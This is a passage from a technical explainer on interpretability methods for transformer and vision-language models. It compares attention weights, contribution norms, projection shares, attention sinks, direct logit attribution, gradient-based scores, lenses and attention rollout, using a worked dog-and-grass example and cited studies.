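Most heat maps combine the heads to show one number per patch for a whole layer, and the result depends on whether the norm is taken before or after combining them. Taking the norm in each head separately gives the dog 0.80 and 0.56, and the grass 0.10 and 0.89. Averaged over the two heads, the dog scores 0.68 and the grass 0.50. But the dog's contributions through the two heads partly cancel. Adding the vectors before taking the norm includes this cancellation, and gives the grass 0.85 and the dog 0.74. Averaging norms misses the cancellation because norms don't include direction, and averaging attention weights has the same problem.

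Kobayashi and colleagues therefore add the heads' vectors before taking the norm when they score a whole layer. Cunningham and Muça Cirone define two versions of the projection share for the same reason. The intra-head version projects each contribution onto its own head's output, so the shares sum to 1 within each head. The inter-head version projects it onto the whole layer's output, so the shares sum to 1 over all heads and tokens. In the dog example, averaging the intra-head shares gives 0.60 for the dog and 0.36 for the grass, which reverses the ranking in the table. The inter-head version assigns 0.17 of the output to head 1 and 0.83 to head 2. The average hides this difference because it counts both heads equally.

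Adding heads together hides which heads read the dog, so it is worth keeping the per-head scores as well.

### Separator tokens in BERT

Before 2020, researchers had noticed that BERT places very large attention weights on the separator token that marks the end of a passage, but that changing those weights made little difference to its predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues reanalysed the same data, 992 Wikipedia extracts of up to 128 tokens, using norms instead of weights. The separators, the opening marker and punctuation all had large weights but made small contributions.

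This was because the attention weight and the length of the output-projected value offset each other. Their rank correlation was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the opening marker, −0.25 for periods and commas, and −0.06 for all other tokens. (An appendix describes the length as that of the weighted vector, but the results table and the discussion both use the unweighted one.) The correlation is across heads, layers and positions, so when a head attends heavily to a separator, it also tends to read a short vector from it. This supports the idea that attending to a separator is a way for a head to do nothing.

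Output-projected values also tended to be shorter for common words. Their length had a rank correlation of 0.75 with a word's frequency rank (rank 1 being the most common word), compared with 0.06 for the attention weight. A map of attention weights would miss most of this discounting. Across all tokens, the standard deviation of the length was only about 22 percent of its mean, so weight and norm often agree on ordinary words. They differ most on the tokens that dominate attention maps.

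### Comparing scores with human word alignments

Translation allows a more direct test because people can mark which source word corresponds to each translated word. Kobayashi and colleagues made their German-to-English model produce the reference translation, and for each English word they chose the German word with either the highest cross-attention weight or the highest norm. They compared these choices with human alignments using the alignment error rate, which increases with both wrong and missing links and is 0 for perfect agreement.

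When a decoder has just read "a" and is about to write "student", early layers mostly attend to the German word for "a", while later layers attend to the word for "student". The researchers therefore scored attention against both the English word just read and the one about to be written. The table shows the error rate in the best layer, averaged over five training runs.

| Model and score | Word about to be written | Word just read |
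|---|---|---|
| 4 heads, attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| 4 heads, norm | 41.4 | 25.0 |
| 8 heads, attention weight | 49.3 | 38.7 |
| 8 heads, norm | 43.4 | 26.3 |

The norm did better in all four comparisons. The gap for the word just read is less certain than it looks, because the weight-based rates varied widely between training runs, with standard deviations of 3.7 and 8.9. For comparison, two dedicated word aligners, fast_align and GIZA++, scored 28.4 and 21.0. As in BERT, the attention weights were misleading mainly because of a special token, the end-of-sentence marker, which had a large weight but a short vector.

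In the 4-head model, the layer with the largest average norm was also the best layer for the word just read, so one could have found it without human alignments. For the word about to be written, the same layer gave an error rate of 83.0, so the largest contributions came from German words whose translation the decoder had already written. A large norm shows that a lot of information arrives at a position, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information to choose the next word.

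*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on 508 sentence pairs with more scores and a second model, a 12-layer multilingual translator called M2M. For the German-to-English model, the error rate was 48.6 with attention weights, 41.4 with norms and 38.8 with distance to the output. For M2M, it was 36.4 with distance and 96.4 with attention weights, which had almost no agreement with the human alignments even in the best layer. Heavy attention to a special token would produce a result like this. Scoring each contribution by its effect on the logit of the reference word gave the lowest error rates, 26.0 for the German-to-English model and 27.3 for M2M.

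These results are good evidence against using raw attention weights in cross-attention. They are weaker evidence for choosing between the other scores, because a human alignment shows which words correspond in meaning, and a model may rely on other words. For example, it might use a German verb to choose the form of an English pronoun, which the test would count as an error. Neither alignment study tested projection.

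### Removing tokens from language models

Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their score by removing tokens in four text-only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek), all with ordinary self-attention. In each head, they ranked tokens by their average score over all later positions and set the output-projected values of the top- or bottom-ranked tokens to zero. They then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when the model predicts the text less well. If the ranking is good, removing the top tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the bottom ones should raise it little.

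The projection share did best, followed by the norm and then attention weights. Adding direction improved the results more than adding length. On multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, Llama also stayed accurate at higher removal rates when projection shares determined which tokens to remove. The ranking mostly held on a second dataset, though DeepSeek did not follow the usual pattern when the researchers removed its top-ranked tokens. The projection share still did best in most conditions when the researchers used a single removal threshold for all layers.

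Two features of the test limit what it shows about cross-attention. Setting a value to zero leaves the attention weights unchanged, so the immediate change in the layer's output is exactly the contribution vector. The test therefore favours scores computed from that vector over the attention weight, and it does not test the weight's other effect, on the softmax. The researchers also ranked tokens by the absolute value of the projection share, so a token that strongly opposed the output counted as important. The advantage in this test therefore comes from measuring alignment with the output, and is little evidence that the sign is useful.

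They also examined which factors drive the score in Llama 3.1 8B. For every token except the first, the attention weight alone explained 45 percent of the variance in projection shares. Weight and length together explained 58 percent, while weight and cosine explained 83 percent. Because the score is by definition the product of these factors, these results describe the score but don't independently test its accuracy. They suggest, however, that an analyst who moves from weights to norms still leaves out the larger correction, the cosine.

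### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that gets a lot of attention weight but passes on little information. In language models that write text from left to right, the first token is usually the sink. Cunningham and Muça Cirone report that it gets 0.71 of the attention weight in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over heads and layers, but only 0.14 of the projection share. They write that accounting for direction as well as length lowers the first token's score more than accounting for length alone. But in their figures for the 1-billion-parameter Llama, the projection score is higher than the norm-based score, at 0.24 compared with 0.15. Their figures for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models are identical on all three scores, which looks like a copying error, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

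Image tokens can be sinks too. Kang, Kim and colleagues studied LLaVA and similar token-insertion models in *See What You Are Told* (2025). In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same patches attracted heavy attention whatever the text token was ("knife" or "cup", for example), even when they had nothing to do with it. The vectors for these patches had extreme values in the same two entries as the vector for the beginning-of-text marker. The researchers labelled a token a sink if either entry was at least 20 times the root mean square of the whole vector. Most of the image sinks were in the background.

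Kang and colleagues then blocked the text tokens from attending to the image sinks, and performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen image tokens caused a large drop. The sinks' contribution norms were also much lower than those of other image tokens. So in these models, a heat map of attention weights will highlight patches that contribute almost nothing to the text tokens.

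The weight on a sink affects the head's output. In the dog example, the background contributes next to nothing, but the attention it receives keeps head 1's output small. If the background's weight passed to the dog and the grass in proportion to their existing weights, they would have weights of 0.67 and 0.33, and the head's output would rise from 0.97 to 3.0.

An experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests that real models depend on this. They treated the attention on sinks as surplus and moved 60 percent of it to the other image tokens. When they did this only in heads that already focused on relevant parts of the image, LLaVA-1.5-7B improved slightly, for instance from 1,495.5 to 1,513.8 on MME, a test of visual perception and reasoning. When they did it in every head, the model stopped producing usable answers and scored zero on all three tests they reported.

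Cunningham and Muça Cirone go further and argue that sinks actively suppress information. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first token's output-projected value pointed slightly away from those of other tokens, with a cosine of about −0.2, while the others had a cosine of about 0.2 with one another. Shrinking the first token's value towards zero steadily increased perplexity, which suggests that the value has an effect. They propose that many small attention weights add up to an unwanted drift in a shared direction, which the sink cancels.

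They also found that a head's output is shortest when the sink has somewhat less than all the attention, and attribute this to the opposing direction. Most of the effect follows from geometry, even without opposition. If the mix of other tokens stays the same, the head's output lies on a straight line between that mix and the sink's value, and the point on the line nearest to zero is usually not the sink's value itself. With a mix of length 1 and a sink value of length 0.5 at right angles to it, the shortest output is 0.45, at a sink weight of 0.80. A cosine of −0.2 between them lowers this to 0.41, at a weight of 0.76. The opposing direction makes the suppression stronger, but an intermediate minimum alone is not evidence of opposition.

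Separate cross-attention layers read only the image, so they have no beginning-of-text marker to absorb unneeded attention, and sinks among the image tokens seem likely. In Llama 3.2 Vision, Lee and colleagues found image tokens that attracted heavy attention from all parts of the text, in one cross-attention layer after another. They took this as a sign that the tokens were important to the image as a whole. Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA but concluded that the tokens were not important. Attention weights alone can't show which interpretation is right for Llama, but the norms of the contribution vectors could help.

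### Trimming image features in Llama 3.2 Vision

Lee and colleagues used the pattern to reduce the computation the model needs. In the first cross-attention layer, they added up the attention each image token received from all the text positions, separately for each head. They then selected a fixed fraction of the tokens for each head, taking those with the highest totals, and passed every token selected for at least one head to the later cross-attention layers. When they selected 15 percent per head, around 40 to 50 percent of the tokens remained on most tests, so the highest-scoring tokens were not the same for every head.

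The table compares this rule with two simpler ones on the 11-billion-parameter model. SEED-Bench is a multiple-choice test, MMVP uses pairs of images that CLIP distinguishes poorly, and LLaVA-Bench requires open-ended answers.

| Image tokens kept | SEED-Bench | MME | MMVP | LLaVA-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.6 | 1,685.9 | 46.7 | 88.3 |
| 41–49%, by attention weight | 71.4 | 1,669.1 | 47.3 | 88.3 |
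| Every second token | 71.8 | 1,627.7 | 46.0 | 85.9 |
| Random half | 67.0 | 1,537.1 | 44.7 | 83.2 |

Keeping every second token, regardless of what the image shows, came close to the full model and slightly beat attention weights on SEED-Bench, though it kept more tokens there (50 percent against 41). The MMVP result for attention weights comes from a more generous setting, in which each head kept 20 percent. At 15 percent, the score was 45.3, slightly below that for keeping every second token. Much of the success therefore comes from redundancy, since neighbouring patches resemble each other and the image encoder has already spread information between them.

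Attention weights carry some information about which tokens to keep. With 15.5 percent of the tokens, the weight-based method scored 1,586.1 on MME, higher than keeping a random half. With a fifth of the tokens, it matched the random half on LLaVA-Bench. The advantage did not extend to the other two tests, where keeping about 14 percent reduced the scores to 62.3 on SEED-Bench and 33.0 on MMVP.

Even so, a token can be important to keep without contributing much. Trimming removes a token's key as well as its value, so the softmax redistributes its weight among the tokens that remain. In the dog example, removing a token completely has a very different effect from setting its values to zero:

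| Token | Mean attention weight | Change in output if its values are zero | Change in output if it is removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| B (grass) | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.07 | 1.96 |

The middle column of changes is the norm. Removing the background changes the output far more than removing either of the other tokens, even though the background has the smallest norm. The grass has the largest norm and projection share but is the safest to remove. Attention weight predicts the effect of removal perfectly in this invented example. It won't always do so, but it has an advantage in any trimming test because removing lightly attended tokens leaves the other weights almost unchanged. A trimming method based on attention weights could therefore work well partly because it keeps the sinks.

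The first cross-attention layer attends to every image token before trimming, so the text has already taken in some information from the discarded patches. The benchmark scores therefore measure how well the model performs with fewer image tokens in its later layers, and don't show how well it would answer if those patches had never been available.

Lee and colleagues did not compare attention weights with norms or projection shares, and such a comparison would still mix a token's contribution with its effect on the softmax. To separate the two, an experimenter could zero the values of the most heavily attended image tokens in the later cross-attention layers while leaving their keys in place. If the answers stayed the same, those tokens would be sinks like the ones in LLaVA, whereas worse answers would mean that the model uses the information in those values.

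## Linking contributions to the model's answer

In the dog photograph, the grass has the longest contribution vector and the largest share of the layer's output, but neither figure measures the grass's effect on the answer. To find out whether a patch made "dog" more likely, an analyst compares the patch's contribution vector with the direction in the residual stream that raises the logit of "dog". Interpretability researchers call this direct logit attribution.

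### Scoring a contribution by its effect on a word

The logit of a word $w$ is the inner product of the last residual stream vector, once normalised, with the word's learned direction $U_w$. Each part of that vector therefore adds its own amount to the logit. For a contribution vector, this amount is

$$c_{ij}^h \cdot r, \qquad r = \frac{\gamma \odot (U_w - U_f)}{\sigma},$$

where $w$ is the answer and $f$ is a word to compare it with. Here $\gamma$ and $\sigma$ are the learned scale and the divisor of the final normalisation, and the analyst holds $\sigma$ at the value recorded on this run. If the normalisation also subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, subtracting the mean of $r$'s entries from $r$ has the same effect.

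Suppose that $r$ is (1, 0) for "dog" minus "cat". Only the first entry of each contribution vector then matters:

| Source token | Head 1 | Head 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.55 |
| B (grass) | 0.10 | −0.40 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.07 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Sum | 0.97 | −0.65 | 0.32 |

The grass makes "dog" less likely relative to "cat". Head 2 puts half of its attention on the dog but still makes the right answer less likely.

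The comparison word is needed because a contribution that raises every logit equally doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) instead compares the answer with the average of the whole vocabulary. Using a single comparison word is more specific, but the scores then depend on the word chosen. If $r$ were (1, −1) for "dog" minus "grass", the dog would score 0.05, the grass −1.10 and the background 0.07, so the same layer favours "dog" over "cat" but "grass" over "dog".

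The method needs an output that one vector, $r$, can represent. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* prompts its models for a one-word answer so that a single logit represents it. For a linear classifier that scores whether a caption matches an image, $r$ is the difference between the classifier's weights for "match" and "no match".

### Adding up the layers with ALTI-Logit

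The same inner product works for every layer. If $x^0$ is the starting vector at the answer position, and $a^l$ and $m^l$ are what the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $l$ add to it, the logit difference is

$$\ell = x^0 \cdot r + \sum_l a^l \cdot r + \sum_l m^l \cdot r .$$

Ferrando and colleagues built the first full attribution method of this kind, ALTI-Logit, in their 2023 paper on how transformers use context. They split each attention term by head and source token, which gives the amount each token's vector adds to the logit in each layer. A token's vector in a late layer also contains information from other tokens, so they use the distance scores from their earlier work to estimate how much of each vector came from each input word. In their example, the vectors at two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". Half of the first vector and a quarter of the second come from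 "upon", so "upon" contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6.

ALTI-Logit was tested on text models by using it to explain why a model preferred one word to another, such as "has" to "have". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide the choice, here the verb's subject, and a good attribution should rank that word near the top. ALTI-Logit and a simpler version that skips the second step both ranked the relevant words higher than methods based on gradients or on deleting input words did. The second step helped most when the subject was far from the verb. When GPT-2 XL chose the wrong form, the relevant word had usually contributed less. Like the human word alignments, these tests assume that the model relies on the expected word.

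GPT-2 Small also has heads like head 2. Given a sentence that introduces Lee and Evelyn and stops just before naming the person Lee gives something to, the model should continue with "Evelyn". Several late heads attend to "Evelyn" and raise its logit, while others attend to it and lower it. A map of attention weights would show both groups attending to "Evelyn", but not their opposite effects on its logit.

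The cross-attention version of this method did best in the word alignment test. It works even when the model gives a higher probability to a word other than the one in the reference translation, but it traces the scores back only to the encoder's output, not to the source words.

ALTI-Logit also leaves the feed-forward terms out of the token scores, so the scores do not add up to the whole logit. If a feed-forward layer converts visual information into the word "dog", the score for the patch that supplied the information does not include that step's contribution.

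### Attention times gradient

Many heat maps multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the answer with respect to that weight. This product is closely related to the direct score. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the logit difference $\ell$ with respect to the layer's output at receiving token $i$. The output is $o_i = \sum_{h,j} \alpha_{ij}^h u_j^h$, so a small increase in one attention weight moves the output along the output-projected value $u_j^h$. By the chain rule,

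$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^h} = u_j^h \cdot g_i
\qquad\text{and so}\qquad
\alpha_{ij}^h \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^h} = c_{ij}^h \cdot g_i .$$

The product equals the inner product of the contribution vector with the gradient at the layer's output. It differs from direct logit attribution only in using $g_i$ instead of $r$. Like the direct score, it doesn't explain the attention weights, because the derivative is computed as if each weight could change alone.

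The two scores agree when the final normalisation is the only later step that uses the layer's output and $\sigma$ is held fixed. In practice, a feed-forward layer nearly always follows, usually with many more layers after it. Suppose the text vector is again (0.5, 0.5), so that adding the layer's output gives (0.82, 1.8). The grass contributes (−0.3, 0.8) of this. The table shows its scores for "dog" minus "cat" in four cases that differ in what follows the layer. The last column is the change in the final logit difference that the grass's contribution vector causes, with the attention weights held fixed.

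| What later layers do | Direct score | Attention × gradient | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| Add half the second entry to the first | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Add half of the second entry's excess over 1.5 to the first | −0.30 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
| Cancel nine tenths of the first entry | −0.30 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

In the second row, a later layer uses grass as evidence of a dog, and only the gradient includes this effect. The gradient is exact there because the later layer is linear. In the third row, the later layer has a threshold at 1.5. Removing the grass would lower the second entry from 1.8 to 1.0, crossing the threshold, but the gradient extends the slope at 1.8 over the whole change and so has the wrong sign. The direct score has the right sign but the wrong size.

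The gradient also covers earlier text positions, where the direct score is zero because the model computes the answer's logit from the last position alone. In LLaVA-1.5 and similar models, some image information goes to the word "ASSISTANT", just before the last token, according to *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models*. Self-attention can then carry it to the last token, a route that a direct score for the image patches doesn't include.

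Standard software also differentiates through the final normalisation, which changes the scores even with no later layers. Multiplying the last vector by a positive number doesn't change the normalised vector, so the gradient has no component along the last vector. The scores of its parts therefore add up to zero instead of the logit difference. Holding $\sigma$ fixed while computing the gradient makes them add up to the logit difference again.

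The attention weight appears as a factor in this score, which helps explain why gradient maps often resemble attention maps. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) proves that, in a model with a single attention layer, the gradient with respect to an input token is linear in the attention weights to a first approximation. The gradient also includes the linear layers that an attention map ignores. According to the paper, these results may not hold for deeper models.

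Some relevance rules keep only the positive products. *GLIMPSE* (2025), a method for vision-language models, follows Chefer and colleagues in setting negative products to zero within each head. In the dog example with $g_i = (1, 0)$, this would remove everything head 2 does and give the grass 0.10. The grass would then appear to support the answer weakly, even though it lowers the answer by 0.30.

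### Gates on head outputs

To score a whole head, an analyst can multiply its output by a gate fixed at 1 and take the derivative of the answer with respect to that gate. This derivative is the inner product of the head's output with the gradient, summed over receiving tokens, so it equals the sum of the attention-times-gradient scores of all the tokens the head reads. In the dog example with nothing after the layer, head 1 scores 0.97 and head 2 scores −0.65.

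One forward and one backward pass give the scores for every head, which makes the method practical for large models. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applies it to a text model with 66 billion parameters, using the gradient of the training loss and averaging the absolute value of each head's score over a dataset. Head 2 would count as important under this rule, but the result wouldn't show that it works against the answer.

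In *Reallocating Attention Across Layers to Reduce Multimodal Hallucination*, Lu, Chu and colleagues (2025) compute gate scores for one output word at a time in vision-language models that write out their reasoning. They use the loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the word's probability, so a negative gradient means that amplifying the head would make the word more likely. They plot absolute values by default but also keep the signs.

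Scores computed from the loss depend on how confident the model is. If "dog" and "cat" were the only possible words, the loss gradient would be the gradient of the logit difference multiplied by $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of "dog". Head 1's score of 0.97 would become about −0.49 when $p$ is 50 percent and about −0.01 when it is 99 percent. Dividing each absolute score by the total for the layer or the model, as Lu and colleagues do, removes this factor. Using the logit difference instead of the loss avoids it.

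The gates also need to come before the output projection, because the projection mixes the heads. Lu and colleagues' appendix places them after it and cuts the result into equal slices, one per head, but no slice belongs to a single head. In the dog example, the first slice would get 0.32 and the second would get 0. The paper's main text correctly puts its multipliers before the projection. If the code for the contribution maps follows the appendix, those maps don't show the effects of individual heads.

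In the paper's main result, Lu and colleagues amplified selected heads and raised accuracy by an average of 4.2 percentage points across three models and five benchmarks. They selected those heads by depth and share of attention on the image, so the improvement doesn't depend on the maps or test the gate scores.

In models with a joint softmax, a gate on the whole head also combines the head's image and text parts. Separate gates like those of Cheng and colleagues would keep these parts apart.

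### Reading a head's output as words

A head that raises the logit for "dog" in one photograph may also raise the logits for other animals, or for nouns in general. Comparing the head's output with every word's direction, not just the one for "dog", can show which words it raises. Researchers call this comparison a logit lens when they apply it to the residual stream partway through a model. The resulting list of words is often noisy for a single input.

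In *Head Pursuit* (2025), Basile, Maiorca and colleagues extend the comparison to many inputs at once. They collect a head's outputs over a dataset and find the word direction that best matches them overall. They then fit the outputs with that direction, subtract the fit and find the direction that best matches the remainder. Repeating this gives a short list of words for the head. In the text model Mistral-7B, one head's list began with "COVID", "Soviet" and "Obama", and another's consisted of the names of months. A logit lens corresponds to the first step of this procedure on a single input.

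One method finds the heads for a topic by restricting the search to a list of words, such as country names, and ranking heads by how much of the variation in their outputs these words can reproduce. It then reverses the sign of the top heads' outputs and observes the effect. As a control, it does the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

Reversing 8 of Mistral's heads (0.8 percent) noticeably reduced performance on quiz questions whose answer was a country. Performance on other quiz questions fell more gradually, and reversing random heads made no significant difference. Reversing heads chosen with an ordinary logit lens affected both kinds of question equally, so those heads were not specific to countries.

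The aim of a second test was to find heads linked to offensive words. The figures are the number of toxic responses after reversing 32 heads, relative to the unmodified model.

| Heads chosen by | Ordinary web prompts | Prompts designed to elicit toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Head Pursuit | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Logit lens | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Chance | 1.13 | 0.95 |

The advantage over the logit lens is small for ordinary prompts. With only 8 heads and the designed prompts, the logit lens did slightly better, at 0.81 against 0.83.

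Basile and colleagues also applied the method to LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where reversing 32 heads disrupted image classification on all six datasets tested. Reversing random heads had much less effect. In captioning, reversing 16 heads removed almost all colour words, so that a "pink sweater" became a "sweater", while a standard measure of caption quality stayed above 80 percent of its original value. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of colour words by more than 60 percent. The same was true for words about feelings and quantities.

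These experiments give good evidence that the word lists reflect something the heads do, but weaker evidence about information flow from image to text. For LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers ranked heads by what they write at the image positions, averaged over patches, rather than at the answer position. They also reversed each head's whole output, including whatever it had read from the text. Reversing a head is more drastic than removing it, because it adds the opposite of what the head wrote. In the dog example, removing head 2 would raise the layer's effect on the answer from 0.32 to 0.97, but reversing it would raise the effect to 1.62.

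### Heads that look and heads that carry the number

A head can contribute to the answer without attending to the image at all. *Counting Circuits* provides the clearest example in its study of how Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a token-insertion model, counts objects. Che, Xue and colleagues made 100 pairs of images with the same layout but different numbers of black dots, such as three and five. They ran the model on one image of each pair while replacing a single head's output with its output for the other image. For 43 of the model's 784 heads, this changed the logit difference for the answer by more than their threshold of 0.05.

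They then decoded each head's output into words with a tuned lens, a linear map with a constant term that is trained for each layer to predict the model's final output. Using a plain logit lens would have meant assuming that a head in the middle of the model writes in the same coordinates as the last layer. For each head, they recorded the share of its attention on the image and the proportion of number words among its ten highest-scoring words.

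Two kinds of important head had many number words on their lists. Routing heads, mostly in layers 18 to 24, attended strongly to the image. One in layer 19 attended to the dots, and its top word was the Chinese word for "three". Aggregation heads, in later layers, attended little to the image. One in layer 26 produced words that closely matched the model's final answer, because earlier layers had already added the count to the text positions.

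The timing fits this account. Replacing the vectors at all the image positions reliably changed the answer until about layer 15. After that, the last prompt token mattered most, with the largest effect at layer 23. The correct number entered the ten most likely words at that position between layers 19 and 26, and ranked first in layers 27 and 28.

A direct score would therefore assign the aggregation heads a large effect on the number word but attribute almost none of it to image tokens. It could also understate the effect of the routing heads, because part of that effect passes through the aggregation heads. Summing the image tokens' direct scores would then make the answer look less dependent on the image than it is. An attention-times-gradient score would include the indirect effect through the aggregation heads, at least to first order.

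The word lists need some caution because the tuned lens adds its whole constant term to every head's output, although that term was meant for the complete residual stream. A head that writes very little would seem to produce whatever words the constant makes likely. This can't account for all the results, because different heads in the same layer produced different words. One head in layer 26 gave "1" whenever the image contained any object. The replacement experiment doesn't use the lens, so it is the better evidence for which heads matter.

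### Later layers that cancel a contribution

The most serious objection to direct logit attribution is that later layers may remove a vector before it reaches the last layer. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a clear case in a four-layer text model. The output of one head in the first layer stayed in the residual stream through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91 percent of it. This removal depended on the six heads reading the first head's output. When the researchers hid that output from the six heads' values, 91 percent of it remained after the third layer's attention, instead of 12 percent.

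The researchers then chose prompts whose most likely next word matched the first head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completed with "bottom". Direct logit attribution showed a high score for the head's contribution to "bottom" over "top". But the score stayed the same when the researchers gave the head 300 random samples of unrelated text, so it didn't depend on the prompt. Four other heads with high scores passed this test because their scores changed sharply.

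Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the scores by activation patching, which replaces a head's activations with those from another input. Subtracting the head's average contribution over many inputs before scoring it would also help in this case, because a constant output would then score zero. The attention-times-gradient score deals with cancellation differently, by including the later heads' response, as in the last row of the table for the grass. The study covers one head in one small model, so it shows that the problem is real but not how common it is.

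Oskin found heavy cancellation in eighteen text models. At the answer position, the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as the net total for it. (The abstract compares them with the supporting contributions, which can't be right if the net total is positive.) Oskin argues that most of this is housekeeping and that one should count only the components needed to reach the net total. Counted this way, 53 feed-forward units and attention channels account for 90 percent of a prediction in the main model. The number is small partly because of how the components are counted. Better evidence for Oskin's view is that eight components were enough to produce the same word with every other component at that position switched off, while eight random ones never were in 115 attempts. For an image trace, the positive and negative totals are still worth reporting separately,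 along with the net score.

### Early layers and the output vocabulary

Contributions from early layers are also a problem, because the same direction may mean something different by the last layer. In Oskin's main model, a vector added before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction by the last layer, while one added in the last third of the model kept up to eight tenths. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) summarises similar evidence about the logit lens, which is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

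A tuned lens corrects for the change of coordinates, but it is trained only to predict the final output. According to the same paper, critics have found that it tends to skip ahead to the final answer on questions with an unstated intermediate step. A tuned lens could therefore decode "dog" from a head's output because the two usually occur together, even if later layers never use that output to predict "dog".

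A newer option is the Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, it measures how a small change in the residual stream alters the last layer's vectors, and averages the resulting matrix over many prompts. If $J$ is the averaged matrix, written for column vectors, the score of a contribution becomes $c_{ij}^h \cdot J^\top r$. Setting $J$ to the identity matrix gives the direct score. Using the matrix for this prompt alone gives attention times gradient, at least for the route that stays at the answer position. The average is less sensitive to the details of one prompt, but it loses whatever later layers do only for this image and question.

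*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that the Jacobian lens, despite its averaging, also gives noisy words in the earliest layers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5 it worked best between about 38 and 92 percent of the model's depth. If the same range held for Llama 3.2 Vision, the first few cross-attention layers would fall outside it. The prompt's own gradient can still score a contribution from one of those layers, because the gradient is already in that layer's coordinates. But the gradient is the slope at one point, and it is least reliable in these layers because so many others follow, so a large score should be checked by changing the contribution and running the rest of the model.

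## Following contributions through many layers to the input

In the dog photograph, the dog token raises the logit of "dog" relative to "cat" by 0.55. But before a cross-attention layer reads the image tokens, the image encoder has already blended information between them, which is called context mixing. The dog token's vector therefore also contains information from the grass and the background, and their vectors contain some information about the dog. Information also spreads between text positions. When a text position reads from the image in one layer, the information stays in its residual stream, where other text positions can read it through self-attention. A trace from the photograph to the answer therefore has to link many layers.

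### How far the encoder mixes its tokens

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, measured context mixing in two text translation models with separate cross-attention layers. In the six-layer encoder of a German-to-English model, 41 percent of the final vector at each position came from the word at that position. In the 12-layer encoder of the multilingual model M2M, the figure was just over 47 percent. These figures depend heavily on the measure. In an earlier study of a text encoder, Brunner and colleagues put the word's own share at about 10 percent, but they could still identify the word from its vector 93 percent of the time.

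Suppose that the encoder's output vectors for the dog photograph have the following make-up:

| Encoder output for | Share from dog patch | Share from grass patch | Share from background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Grass | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Background | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The logit scores for the three encoder outputs were 0.55, −0.30 and 0.07. Passing them back through these shares gives the dog patch 0.55 × 0.7 − 0.30 × 0.3 + 0.07 × 0.3, or 0.32. The grass patch gets −0.06 and the background patch 0.07.

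This calculation makes the strong assumption that every part of a vector comes from the patches in the same proportions. The part of the grass vector that lowers the logit of "dog" might come entirely from the grass patch, even if 30 percent of the vector comes from the dog. In that case, the calculation attributes too little of the decrease to the grass patch. Every method below that multiplies tables of shares or scores has this weakness.

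### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema proposed the simplest way to link layers, attention rollout, in 2020. It treats each token in each layer as a node in a network and each attention weight as the strength of a link. The strength of a path is the product of its links, and an input token's influence on a later token is the sum over all paths between them. Matrix multiplication computes this sum. In the form that Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, describe, the calculation is

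$$\text{Rollout} = \hat{A}^L \cdots \hat{A}^2 \hat{A}^1, \qquad \hat{A}^l = \tfrac{1}{2}A^l + \tfrac{1}{2}I ,$$

where $A^l$ holds the attention weights of layer $l$, averaged over heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The identity stands for the residual connection, which carries each token's own vector forward.

The table shows the shares rollout would give for one encoder layer in which the dog position attends to the dog, grass and background with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the other two positions attend to them with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The text position's average cross-attention weights were 0.35, 0.25 and 0.40. Multiplying these weights by the shares and summing for each patch gives 0.44 for the dog, 0.26 for the grass and 0.30 for the background. The dog now ranks first only because every encoder position attends to it.

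Rollout has the same faults as attention weights because it ignores the values. It also fixes the residual connection's share of the result at half, and it gives the same map whether the analyst asks about "dog" or "cat". Chefer and colleagues object that it can't distinguish positive from negative contributions, so relevance accumulates where they should cancel. With ten encoder layers like the one above, rollout would describe all three output vectors as almost exactly 50 percent dog, 30 percent grass and 20 percent background, so the map would no longer depend on which vector the text attends to.

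### Relevance rules for two streams

Chefer and colleagues replace each attention weight with the product of the weight and its gradient, which equals the inner product of the contribution vector with the gradient at the layer's output. They set negative products to zero and then average over heads:

$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^h \odot A^h\big)^+ .$$

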